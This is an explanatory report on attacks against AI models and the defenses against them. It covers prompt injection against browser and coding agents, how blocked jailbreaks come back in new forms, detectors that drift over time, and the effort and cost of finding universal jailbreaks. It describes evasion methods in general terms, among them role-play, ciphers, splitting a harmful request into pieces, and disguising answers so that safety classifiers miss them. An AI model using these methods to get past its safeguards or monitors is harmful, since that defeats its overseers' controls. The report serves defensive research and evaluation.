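Companies sometimes fix vulnerabilities with little or no public notice. SecurityWeek reports that the researcher Aonan Guan found a second hole in Claude Code's network sandbox and that, according to Guan, Anthropic patched it silently. The earlier sandbox fix was only slightly more visible, because its release note described a bug in network settings without mentioning security, and the catalogue entry covered a software library that Claude Code uses, not Claude Code itself. A programmer who had relied on the sandbox in November 2025 could easily have missed that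 it hadn't been working. Companies have a reason to delay disclosure, since not everyone updates at once, but users eventually need to know so that they can replace any passwords or keys that may have leaked.

### Hardening browser and coding agents

Developers also try to find injections before outsiders do. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). OpenAI trained a language model to attack the Atlas agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from which of its attempts succeed. The attacker model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before producing a final version.

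This gives OpenAI two advantages over outsiders. It can search with far more computing power than most attackers, and it can use the agent's private reasoning, which users don't see. The detailed feedback matters because an injection may need to steer the agent through dozens or hundreds of steps to complete a harmful task. An attacker that learned only whether the final step had worked would have very little information for improving its injections. OpenAI reports that its attacker found strategies that hadn't come up in its human testing or in outside reports.

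When the attacker finds a new class of injection, OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that currently work against it. It also uses the records of those attacks to improve monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. OpenAI can put real attacks it sees in use through the same process. Fortune quotes Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, as hoping that "rapid response loops" will keep OpenAI ahead of its adversaries.

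OpenAI's account doesn't show how fast the loop is. It describes one completed cycle, which ended with a retrained agent for all Atlas users, but it doesn't say when the attack was discovered or give attack success rates from before or after the retraining. OpenAI controls both the attacker and the old versions of the agent, so it could fairly easily publish the date and the rates, ideally with the results of fresh attacks on the new version.

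The automated attacker also helps mainly with one of the two kinds of repair, making the agent more resistant, because it looks for text that misleads the agent. The two ChatGPT flaws that Check Point published in 2026 were in the surrounding software, one in a code environment and the other in a page preview. An attacker trained to write persuasive emails might never find a fault in popup permissions. OpenAI did find the first flaw internally, so it clearly has other ways of looking. After the Lockdown Mode bypass, Check Point said that controls on the model are only as good as the application around it, and TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* took its headline from those remarks.

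Anthropic has published an attack success rate, which OpenAI's account lacks. With Anthropic's new safeguards in place, an automated attack on its browser agent succeeded 1.4 percent of the time. Even a low rate matters for prompt injection because one attacker can target many people. If an attacker emailed a planted instruction to 10,000 people whose agents each had a 1.4 percent chance of obeying, about 140 agents would obey. A company that blocks the instructed action protects all 10,000 people, at least from attacks by that route.

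Agents have continued to fail in outside tests since then. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a June 2026 talk in which Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. The next month, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's low figure, because researchers who can try many approaches and need only one to work will usually find one, even against an agent that resists most of them.

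Makers of coding agents have mostly responded by keeping a person involved. The Stack reports that Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, tested Copilot with different models and found that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted best but could still be tricked reliably. Stepankin expects that better models may eventually need fewer confirmations from users, but thinks that for now people have to watch what the model does. OpenAI similarly tells Atlas users to read confirmation requests carefully, keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, and give it narrow tasks, since a broad instruction such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for planted text to take over the agent.

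Confirmations block an attack route only while the user reads them carefully. A programmer who approves fifty harmless commands in a morning may well approve the fifty-first without reading it, and the file-name attack on Copilot Chat relied on such approvals. Each extra confirmation also makes the agent less useful, so developers want to remove as many as they safely can. If they remove them because a new model scores better on injection tests, they are relying on the model's resistance instead of a barrier in the software, and nothing else will stop an attack that gets past the model.

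## How blocked methods return in new forms

Attackers often bring a blocked method back with small changes, as Radware did with the ChatGPT data leak. How often this happens depends on which attacks count as the same.

### When two jailbreaks are the same

The narrowest rule treats two jailbreaks as the same if they share most of their wording. A broader rule groups them by technique, such as role-play or encoding.

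The broadest rule groups jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 analysis that names two such weaknesses. One is a conflict between goals, such as between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. The other is a gap in coverage, where safety training never included many forms of text that the model can read.

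In an invented example, a developer blocks five jailbreaks in January, and attackers find three new ones by June.

| Jailbreak | Status | Technique | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A character without rules | Blocked | Role-play | Conflicting goals |
| 2. A scene from a novel | Blocked | Role-play | Conflicting goals |
| 3. A request in one code | Blocked | Encoding | Gap in coverage |
| 4. A request in another code | Blocked | Encoding | Gap in coverage |
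| 5. A claim to official authority | Blocked | False authority | Conflicting goals |
| 6. Number 1 with some words misspelled | New | Role-play | Conflicting goals |
| 7. A character in an entirely new story | New | Role-play | Conflicting goals |
| 8. A request in a rare language | New | Translation | Gap in coverage |

The recurrence rate is the share of the five blocked jailbreaks that came back, and it depends on what counts as coming back. If a new jailbreak must share the blocked one's wording, only number 1 came back, and the rate is 20 percent. If it must share the technique, both role-plays came back, and the rate is 40 percent. If it only has to exploit the same weakness, all five came back, and the rate is 100 percent. Depending on the rule, it would be truthful to say either that four of the developer's five fixes held or that none did.

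Another measure is the share of new jailbreaks that reuse something old. Of the three new jailbreaks, one reuses old wording, two use an old technique and all three exploit an old weakness. Research on whether attackers invent new methods usually measures this share, which can be high even when most blocked methods never return.

The wording rule is useful for checking a filter that blocks known phrases. The technique rule is better for checking a classifier, which should generalize beyond its training examples. The weakness rule is nearly useless for measuring speed because, with only two weaknesses to choose from, almost any working jailbreak counts as a return.

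Real jailbreaks are harder to sort because many combine several techniques. Maple and colleagues give each attack a single label, based on which of 17 mechanisms dominates, but this can hide the return of a blocked method. If a developer blocks an encoded request inside a role-play and the same encoding later reappears inside a fake document, the two attacks may get different labels.

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) proposes labelling the parts of an attack separately. McHugh, who works at the security company Preamble, observes that two analysts can't agree on whether a DAN prompt and invisible text in a résumé are the same kind of thing. The scheme has seven components, including the document that carries the instruction, how the attacker hides it and the route by which results get out. It also records what the attacker wants the system to do, since many differently worded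 instructions can lead an agent to the same action. An analyst could then say that an attack had returned with the same aim but was hidden in a new way.

There is some evidence that software also tends to group together prompts that use the same techniques. *SoK* (2026) used a program to cluster prompt-injection templates from several test collections. Two templates from the same collection landed in the same cluster 98 percent of the time if they used the same set of techniques, and 39 percent if they didn't. Several clusters came almost entirely from one collection, though, so the program may have grouped templates partly by their collection's style.

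### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* is the most detailed study of how jailbreaks change over time and whether a defense can keep up. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated from February to December 2023. The harmless requests come from people's logged conversations with a chatbot.

Most of the jailbreaks are simulated. The researchers produced 3,000 by drawing ten a day from 76 prompts taken from a jailbreak-sharing site. Half the draws favored prompts with the most votes, to imitate novices who use well-known jailbreaks. The other half favored prompts that were gaining votes fastest, to imitate people who follow trends. About 900 more jailbreaks came from the collection behind the DAN study. The researchers relabeled that collection by hand and removed prompts that worked for only one purpose. They then attached a different harmful request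 to nearly every jailbreak.

The researchers trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks, using only the first month of data. They set it to flag no more than 0.1 percent of harmless requests. It missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later.

One remedy is to retrain the detector every week on examples labeled by people, but this takes a lot of work. In the study, letting the detector label each week's prompts itself and then retraining it as if those labels were correct worked as well as using true labels. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period.

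| Detector | Missed, with 1% false alarms | Missed, with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on true labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Self-labeling works only while the detector labels nearly all new prompts correctly, so it needs enough labeled data at the start and frequent updates. With one week of labeled data instead of a month, and 0.3 percent false alarms allowed, the self-trained detector missed 2.7 percent of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2 percent for one retrained on true labels. Retraining it every two months instead of every week raised the miss rate to 4.5 percent, the same as never retraining. Retraining only on the prompts it was least sure about, which would have saved computing time, also made it slightly worse than a detector trained once.

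The researchers built a second system, a monitor for attacks unlike any in the training data. It starts with answers that a separate filter has classified as harmful. A language model splits the user's prompt into the jailbreak and the request, and the monitor tries the jailbreak on a small model with ten other requests, each about a different type of harm. If the small model's answers cover at least five of these types, the monitor flags the prompt as a universal jailbreak.

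With 1 percent false alarms, the monitor missed 4.1 percent of the jailbreaks that had obtained a harmful answer, and 18.5 percent of all attempts. The retrained detector did much better, but the monitor's performance stayed constant over the ten months. On two automated attacks that weren't in the dataset, the monitor caught 51 and 79 percent of the prompts that obtained harmful answers, while the retrained detector caught 10 and 14 percent. Because the monitor acts after the model has answered, it is more useful for alerting analysts to a new kind of attack than for blocking one.

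The retrained detector therefore missed about one in 500 jailbreaks of the kinds people were sharing in 2023, and roughly nine in ten of a kind it hadn't seen. Its success depended on attacks changing slowly, and the dataset probably makes them seem to change more slowly than they did. More than three-quarters of the jailbreaks were drawn from only 76 texts, so a "new" one was often a familiar text with a different request attached. Half of those draws were also based on total votes, which would keep popular older texts appearing. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to evade it.

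Jailbreaks are also far more common in the dataset than they would be in ordinary use. They make up about a sixth of it, so a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent adds only about 20 wrong labels to nearly 3,900 right ones. If only one request in 10,000 were a jailbreak, about ten of every eleven requests that the same detector flagged and retrained on would be harmless. A developer could reduce the problem by having people check the flagged requests, but then the method would no longer work without human labor.

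Later work has tried to detect unfamiliar attacks sooner. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests statistically whether a run of attacks comes from a known method. The test compares the internal state that each prompt produces in the model with the states that known methods produce, and raises an alarm if the recent prompts don't fit even the closest known method. The more sensitive version detected 65 percent of unfamiliar methods, and a version that considers only the last twelve prompts detected 46 percent. Adding either version to an existing defense raised the share of originally successful jailbreaks that were caught by 7 to 10 percentage points. However, the test assumes a stream of attack prompts, which a real service would first have to pick out of its ordinary traffic.

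Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025) warn in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* that new jailbreaks often produce internal states close to those of harmless prompts. Their guard compares new prompts with stored internal states from past attacks, which may miss these jailbreaks, so they added a second check in which one model drafts an answer and another reviews it.

Evidence from real changes in traffic is still scarce. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a monitor detected real jailbreaks in 17 of 20 runs, but the researchers chose when the jailbreaks began. They acknowledge that this doesn't test a naturally occurring change.

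### Learning from a single example

In an earlier study, *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) examined how much a defender can learn from one successful attack. They noted that attackers had publicly broken even advanced defenses within hours of release, and proposed that developers aim to respond quickly to each new jailbreak instead of trying to build a system that resists every attack.

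The researchers tested this with six published attack strategies. They gave the defense one successful prompt from each. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per strategy, covering many harmful requests, and the researchers trained a classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests. They adjusted its threshold so that harmless requests were refused about as often as before.

The classifier cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new prompts that used the same strategies. The researchers also prepared a variant of each strategy that the defense hadn't seen. For example, they switched the encoding strategy to a different code and added more examples to the strategy that fills the prompt with them. On these variants, the classifier cut the success rate by a factor of more than 15.

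Both results are good, but the difference between them is large. If a strategy and its mildly altered variant had each worked 500 times in 1,000 before the fix, the original would now work about 2 times and the variant about 32 times, or about sixteen times as often. Anthropic's 99 percent figure for its Fable 5 classifier corresponds to the test on the original strategies.

After one example, filters that matched patterns in the text cut the success rate of the original strategies more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effectiveness on the variants than the trained classifier did. Adding 1,000 imitations per strategy reduced the share of attacks that got past the trained classifier from 12 percent to about 1.3 percent, averaged over original and altered strategies.

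The "unfamiliar" attacks in this study were all variants of strategies the defense had already seen, so the study did not test new strategies. The researchers also wrote the variants in advance and did not adjust them to get past the new classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how a rapid response system works might design attacks to evade it.

Rapid response also depends on the developer noticing a successful jailbreak before it does much harm. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognize a harmful answer after the model had given it. They think the approach suits misuse that takes many exchanges over a long period, but is a poor fit when a single answer could cause serious harm.

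### Old elements in new combinations

If attackers mostly rearrange old techniques, a defender who knows them all should be able to anticipate many new attacks. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) proposes this hypothesis after an analysis of 32 papers describing attacks. The study used language models to extract the "skills" in each attack and condense them into a dictionary. It found that combinations of a few earlier skills could account for later attacks, and that the account improved as the dictionary grew, though some improvement was inevitable because a larger dictionary can describe almost anything more closely. The paper also reports that training a model on varied combinations of skills made it more resistant to attacks it hadn't seen.

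*AI Security Leaderboard* shows that attackers can combine old elements in more than 100 million valid ways. The testers gathered 67 elements, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, and the others add a persona, disguise the text or follow up on the first answer. The testers usually adapted an idea instead of copying a published prompt, because they expected developers to have blocked widely circulated prompts.

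Testers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. By the testers' 75 percent standard, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the chosen ones were universal jailbreaks on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, compared with 18 and 231 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500.

These counts depend greatly on which jailbreaks are treated as the same. The tester's choices contained 385 different jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 when counted by wording, but at most 23 when counted by the element that carries the request. The random and expert combinations also tended to succeed in the same areas, which suggests that the expert was exploiting known weak points more efficiently rather than finding new ones. A developer may therefore have far fewer problems to fix than the number of jailbreaks implies.

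Fixing jailbreaks in one area doesn't necessarily prevent them in others. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In chemistry, explosives, cyberattacks, and radiological and nuclear threats, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

People who attack models by hand also often combine techniques. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports that most of the jailbreak attempts in its collection used several at once. Role-play was the most frequent, appearing in combinations 331 times. DAN prompts, by then more than two years old, succeeded in 7 of 22 cases. According to *Compositional Jailbreaking* (2026), an attacker who can't build a sophisticated jailbreak may still succeed by chaining techniques that are easy to find but weak on their own.

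Encoding is another old jailbreak method that keeps returning. Of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested in May 2026, 19 used ciphers to disguise requests and answers, an approach that researchers had already published in 2023. Most of the 28 came from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, through Anthropic's bounty program or government institutes, and the rest came from academic papers. Because Zhu and colleagues chose the set to cover a wide range of techniques, the proportion that used ciphers doesn't show how common encoding is among current jailbreaks.

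A jailbreak can also be common in a collection without working well. When Zhu and colleagues ran the jailbreaks against Anthropic's latest biology classifier, most of them almost never got past it. Some elaborate ciphers got past it 52 to 92 percent of the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy on science questions by about a third. An automated attack performed best, getting past the classifier 92 to 100 percent of the time and reducing the model's accuracy by less than 5 percent.

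Better models can make old ciphers more useful, as Chu and colleagues found with GPT-4. Averaged over all the jailbreaks Zhu and colleagues tested, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33 percent of its accuracy on science questions, while Claude Opus 4.6, when allowed to reason at length, lost under 8 percent. This is partly because larger models can decode ciphers that Haiku can't. Developers may therefore need to block a cipher that they could ignore a year earlier, when it produced nonsense.

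Studies of recombination probably underestimate how much is new. Researchers who assemble attacks from a list of known elements will find only combinations of those elements, and a paper about a new attack is likely to describe it in existing vocabulary. The retrained detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* mostly missed two automated attacks, which shows that a different kind of attack can matter a great deal even if it is rare.

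### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Developers and researchers often test a defense on a list of known attacks. These prompts worked on some earlier system and then became well known, so the people building the defense have probably seen them or trained it on similar ones. An attacker instead tries a prompt on the current system, keeps whatever gets furthest and changes it again, which leads toward prompts the defense handles badly.

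If a defense blocks 99 percent of rewordings, only 1 percent of attacks in a fixed test would succeed. But a persistent attacker would probably get past it within a hundred tries, and sooner if the failed attempts gave useful clues.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, the success rate rose above 90 percent for most of the defenses.

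Some of the defenses had looked almost perfect on fixed tests. Two that add wording to remind the model of its real task let through as few as 1 percent of standard injections but over 95 percent of adapted ones. For a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2 to 96 percent. Three of four separate filters failed more than 90 percent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 percent.

Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the added wording and those that worked without it, so attackers didn't need a new technique to get past it. Under the technique rule, the same attacks had returned in different words. Training on known attacks had a similar weakness, because the examples were too narrow for the model to learn a general defense. The researchers think such training can help more if it keeps generating new attacks against the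 model as it learns, at least against those kinds of attack.

People remained better attackers than the automated methods. More than 500 people took part in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, and together the participants beat every defense they faced. On a selected set of tasks, the participants as a group succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time.

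The researchers wanted to know whether a defense could be beaten, not how much work it would take, so they allowed themselves a lot of computing power. Their attack on the filters could also see each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service might not reveal. An ordinary attacker therefore might not succeed nine times in ten. The researchers still think filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

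A similar gap appears on newer commercial models, though at much lower success rates. In Franco's tests of Claude Fable 5, a search through many rewordings succeeded more than 100 times as often as fixed templates did.

Maple and colleagues don't disclose the attacks in their benchmark, partly so that developers can't tune their models to it. Secrecy makes the score harder to inflate, but the attacks still don't adapt to the defense. Fixed tests also become outdated. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) points out that adding a newly published attack to a test suite often takes manual work specific to the paper describing it, which makes it hard to keep a suite current enough to compare systems over time.

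An average over known attacks can also hide a serious weakness. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested a general-purpose language model as a detector of prompt injections. The model missed 8 percent of attacks in a jailbreak category but 80 percent in one called "indirect hijack", which was also the worst category for three purpose-built detectors. The model would score well on a test made up mostly of jailbreaks, and attackers would have good reason to use indirect hijacks instead.

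### Superficial fixes or slow attackers

One reading of this evidence is that most fixes are superficial. Developers block the examples they have seen, and attackers keep using the same methods in a different form. The misspelled DAN prompts, the sixteenfold gap in *Rapid Response* and the results of Nasr and colleagues all support this. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* adds a theoretical argument. It models a contest between a defender and an attacker who hides a harmful aim by combining skills, and finds that the attacker has inherent advantages.

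Recurrence may instead help defenders. If next month's attacks resemble this month's, a defender can learn from the attacks it catches. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, weekly retraining kept the miss rate below 1 percent. If attackers draw on a limited set of techniques, a developer can also train on combinations of them before anyone uses them. None of 1,500 combinations tried on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was a universal jailbreak, which suggests that some developers have become good at resisting known techniques.

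The readings partly concern different attackers. People who copy a popular prompt from a website behave much like the simulated users in *JailbreaksOverTime*, and a frequently updated classifier should stop most of them. Experts who can test many versions of a prompt against the live system are closer to the attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues. A developer could therefore truthfully report blocking nearly all the jailbreaks people send, even though the few people able to adapt their prompts still get through.

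The argument that fixes are superficial seems stronger for the most dangerous kinds of misuse, because a single skilled attacker may be enough to cause serious harm. The best evidence for slow change also comes from simulated users in 2023 who never tried to evade the detector. The leaderboard results are more recent, but the testers left out attacks that adapt to their target.

There is little direct evidence from deployed products for either reading. A direct test would regularly try to revive each method a developer has blocked and count the successes, with a stated rule for what counts as the same method. *JailbreaksOverTime* follows a detector through a partly simulated year, and *Rapid Response* tests prepared variants against a laboratory system. The leaderboard comes closer because its testers adapted public techniques and ran them on commercial models, but they didn't record which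 techniques each developer had already blocked.

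## How much effort a new jailbreak takes

Reports of progress against jailbreaks mostly cite effort to break, meaning how hard it is to find a working jailbreak. Outsiders can measure this as soon as a model comes out, without any dates from its developer. Time to fix covers only methods the developer already knows about, so it doesn't measure how hard it is to find the next one. A developer could block every reported jailbreak within a day even if attackers needed only ten minutes to find another.

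These measurements usually cover the effort of finding a jailbreak but not the effort of using it. Anthropic's draft severity scale scores the two separately. One person may spend weeks on a method that others can copy in seconds.

The more effort a jailbreak takes to find, the less often new ones appear, which slows the cycle. In an invented example, attackers together spend 10 hours a week looking for jailbreaks of one model, and each jailbreak works for a week. If a jailbreak takes 10 minutes to find, they find 60 a week and practically always have one that works. If it takes 7 hours, or 42 times as long, they find about 1.4 a week and, by the earlier formula, still have a working one 76 percent of the time. That share would fall if the developer also fixed jailbreaks faster or if the attackers gave up.

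### From ten minutes to seven hours

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute pose as attackers to test developers' safeguards. By December 2025 they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The answers they obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

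The institute compared two models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. On the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, and the jailbreak succeeded 98 percent of the time. On the later model, an expert spent more than 7 hours developing a new and more complex attack, which succeeded 89 percent of the time. The institute expects that a novice would have needed far longer.

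The expert looked up a public method in the first test but had to invent one in the second. If the first developer had already blocked the public method, the expert would have had to invent one there too, and nobody knows how long that would have taken. Some of the 40-fold difference may therefore exist because the first developer had not fixed a known weakness.

The institute doesn't name the models or their developers. It also hasn't published how many people attacked each model or how much their times varied, so readers can't tell how much luck affected the result. As a rough estimate, if a tester has the same chance of success in every minute, the chance that one search takes at least *r* times as long as another, equally hard search is 1/(1 + *r*). This is 17 percent for a fivefold difference and 2.4 percent for a 40-fold one. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result if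 the institute picked the two models at random, but more likely to if it picked them from many for their contrast. The institute notes that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and harms one measures.

Davies, who works on these tests, calls hours a "pretty rough metric". The institute's staff have also developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenses have improved, so seven hours of their work in 2025 probably achieved more than seven hours would have a year earlier. The figures may therefore understate how much the safeguards improved.

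### Differences between harms, developers and kinds of access

The same team's times vary nearly as much between models and subjects as they did over those six months.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different harms | 10 minutes (other harmful content) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
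| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

Developers have put the most work into safeguards for biology, partly because blocking the most dangerous biological questions inconveniences fewer users. Few people have a harmless reason to ask them. The AI Security Institute found that, even in biology, some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

So far, more capable models seem only slightly harder to fool, even if they better understand what a user is trying to do. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security firm Gray Swan, more capable models resisted attacks slightly better, but scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for under 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvement mainly to investment in safeguards such as separate classifiers and extra training. If that is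 right, developers can't rely on greater capability alone to reduce the problem, but a company that is behind can catch up by spending more on safeguards.

Open-weight models are about 15 times easier to jailbreak, according to the summary of Davies's talk. Someone who has the weights can easily remove the model's trained refusals and run it without any classifier, though often they don't need to. For *Security Stress Test*, researchers at FAR.AI took a jailbreak posted on social media for the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 and found that it worked unchanged on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

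Open models limit how much protection a hard-to-break closed model can provide. The institute cites outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025. An attacker who can't break a closed model's safeguards could wait until an open model has the same abilities. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* (2026), from F5, a company that sells security products, describes the capability gap as narrowing while the security gap stays the same.

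### How layered classifiers raise the effort

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first classifier system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. One classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer. Attackers got around them by scattering pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and having the model reassemble them. They also had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to the second classifier, which didn't see the request.

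Anthropic responded with a classifier that checks the answer together with the request, which makes a disguised answer easier to recognize. But running this larger classifier on every conversation made the safeguards use 50% more computation. The company then added a first stage that uses less computation to screen every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, which has two stages. The first is a probe that estimates whether an exchange is harmful from the internal activity the model already produces while writing its answer, so it takes almost no extra compute. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, which blocks or allows each exchange based on a weighted average of the probe's score and a separate classifier's score.

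An attacker can get through this system by getting past the probe alone, because the second stage checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates. However, the probe escalates about 110 times as many exchanges as the system finally blocks, so an attack has to look very harmless to avoid escalation. An escalated attack has to keep the two detectors' combined score low. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so a disguise that works on one is less likely to work on the other. The attacker also has to get past the model's own training to refuse.

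Elaborate disguises can also make a model's answers worse, as did some of the ciphers that Zhu and colleagues tested. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other. An attacker who wants expert help needs a method that evades the classifiers and leaves the model's abilities mostly intact, which is presumably harder to find.

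Anthropic paid outside testers to attack four successive systems. The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to at least six of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Model it protected | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Jailbreaks per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
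|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

These are among the few published figures that follow one developer's safeguards through several versions under a similar protocol. The jailbreak rate fell by almost three-quarters from the oldest system to the newest, but the counts are small. If the newest system were as easy to break as the oldest, testers would have had about a 12 percent chance of finding at most one jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. The three newer systems combined give stronger evidence of a decline, with 8 jailbreaks in about 993,000 attempts, less than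 half the oldest system's rate. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards partway through, which could have raised or lowered the measured rate.

The drop in computation is much clearer than the gain in robustness. It also matters for security, because a company is more likely to run a safeguard on all its traffic if the safeguard needs little computation. All four systems refuse only a tiny share of ordinary traffic. That share rose slightly in the last step, from 0.036 to 0.050 percent, but remains far below the 0.38 percent Anthropic reported for its original classifiers.

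### Counting the hours that fail

In the same tests, the person who found the only high-risk jailbreak of the newest system took 30 hours, while all the testers together spent about 1,736 hours. The total is closer to what an attacker should expect to spend, because most people who start looking don't find anything. Leaving out failed searches underestimates the average effort, just as leaving out jailbreaks that still work underestimates the average lifespan.

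Counting only successful searches can reverse a comparison. Nobody in the program found a jailbreak that got the newest system to answer all eight questions, while the second system in the table had one, which took 100 hours. Judged by successful searches alone, the second system looks harder to break. The 7 hours from the British tests also describe a successful search, but the institute's experts have succeeded every time, so that figure leaves out fewer failures.

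A bounty program can also miss jailbreaks that a more determined attacker would find. No participant found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system that had no probe to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. Automated search can reduce the effort a jailbreak takes, because a program can test and revise prompts much faster than a person can.

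Participants in a bounty may also have less reason to persist than a real attacker. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an earlier test in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get one model to answer ten forbidden questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. Divided across all those hours, one full prize would have been less than $5 an hour. Someone planning an attack wouldn't be comparing the work with other ways to earn money.

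Claude Fable 5 went through a similar program before its release. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* (Bansal) reports that participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If their chance of success per hour was constant, this implies with 95 percent confidence that people like them would need at least 330 hours on average to find one. Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak on June 30, 2026, three weeks after launch.

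Fable 5's safeguards disrupted users more than the earlier classifiers did. According to Bansal, Fable 5 passed requests to a weaker model less than 5 percent of the time. That rate could be up to a hundred times the 0.05 percent refusal rate in the table, though Fable 5's safeguards also cover cyberattacks and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic has since loosened the biology classifier, so the hours spent before launch may not be a good guide to the current version.

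How long testers have with a model matters too. Some now get days instead of weeks before a release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A developer can truthfully announce that outside experts found no universal jailbreak after either amount of time, so the announcement means little unless it includes the number of hours they spent testing.

### The price of breaking four models

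FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates effort as the average amount of money an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak by trying random combinations of known techniques. FAR.AI tested models from four companies with the same set of attacks in June and July 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 |
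| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two figures are statistical minimums, because no combination worked on those models. Zero successes in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, which is a sixth of Gemini's rate. That would make the two models at least six times as expensive to break as Gemini, but the estimate is about fifty times. The rest of the difference must come from other parts of the calculation, perhaps including the price of each test. The minimums also depend on how much testing FAR.AI did. They would rise if another 10,000 combinations failed, even with no change to the models. FAR.AI found that other ways of estimating the cost changed the dollar figures but not the order of the models.

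An experienced tester can find a universal jailbreak in far fewer tries than a random search. Judging by how often one such tester's chosen combinations worked, that tester would have needed one or two tries for Grok 4.5, compared with about 16 for a random search, and about two for Gemini, compared with about 56.

The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and someone without them would spend more. They also exclude attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which the testers expect to be especially useful against the most resistant models. The $14,000 minimum for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol applies only to this kind of search, and an attacker with a better method might spend less.

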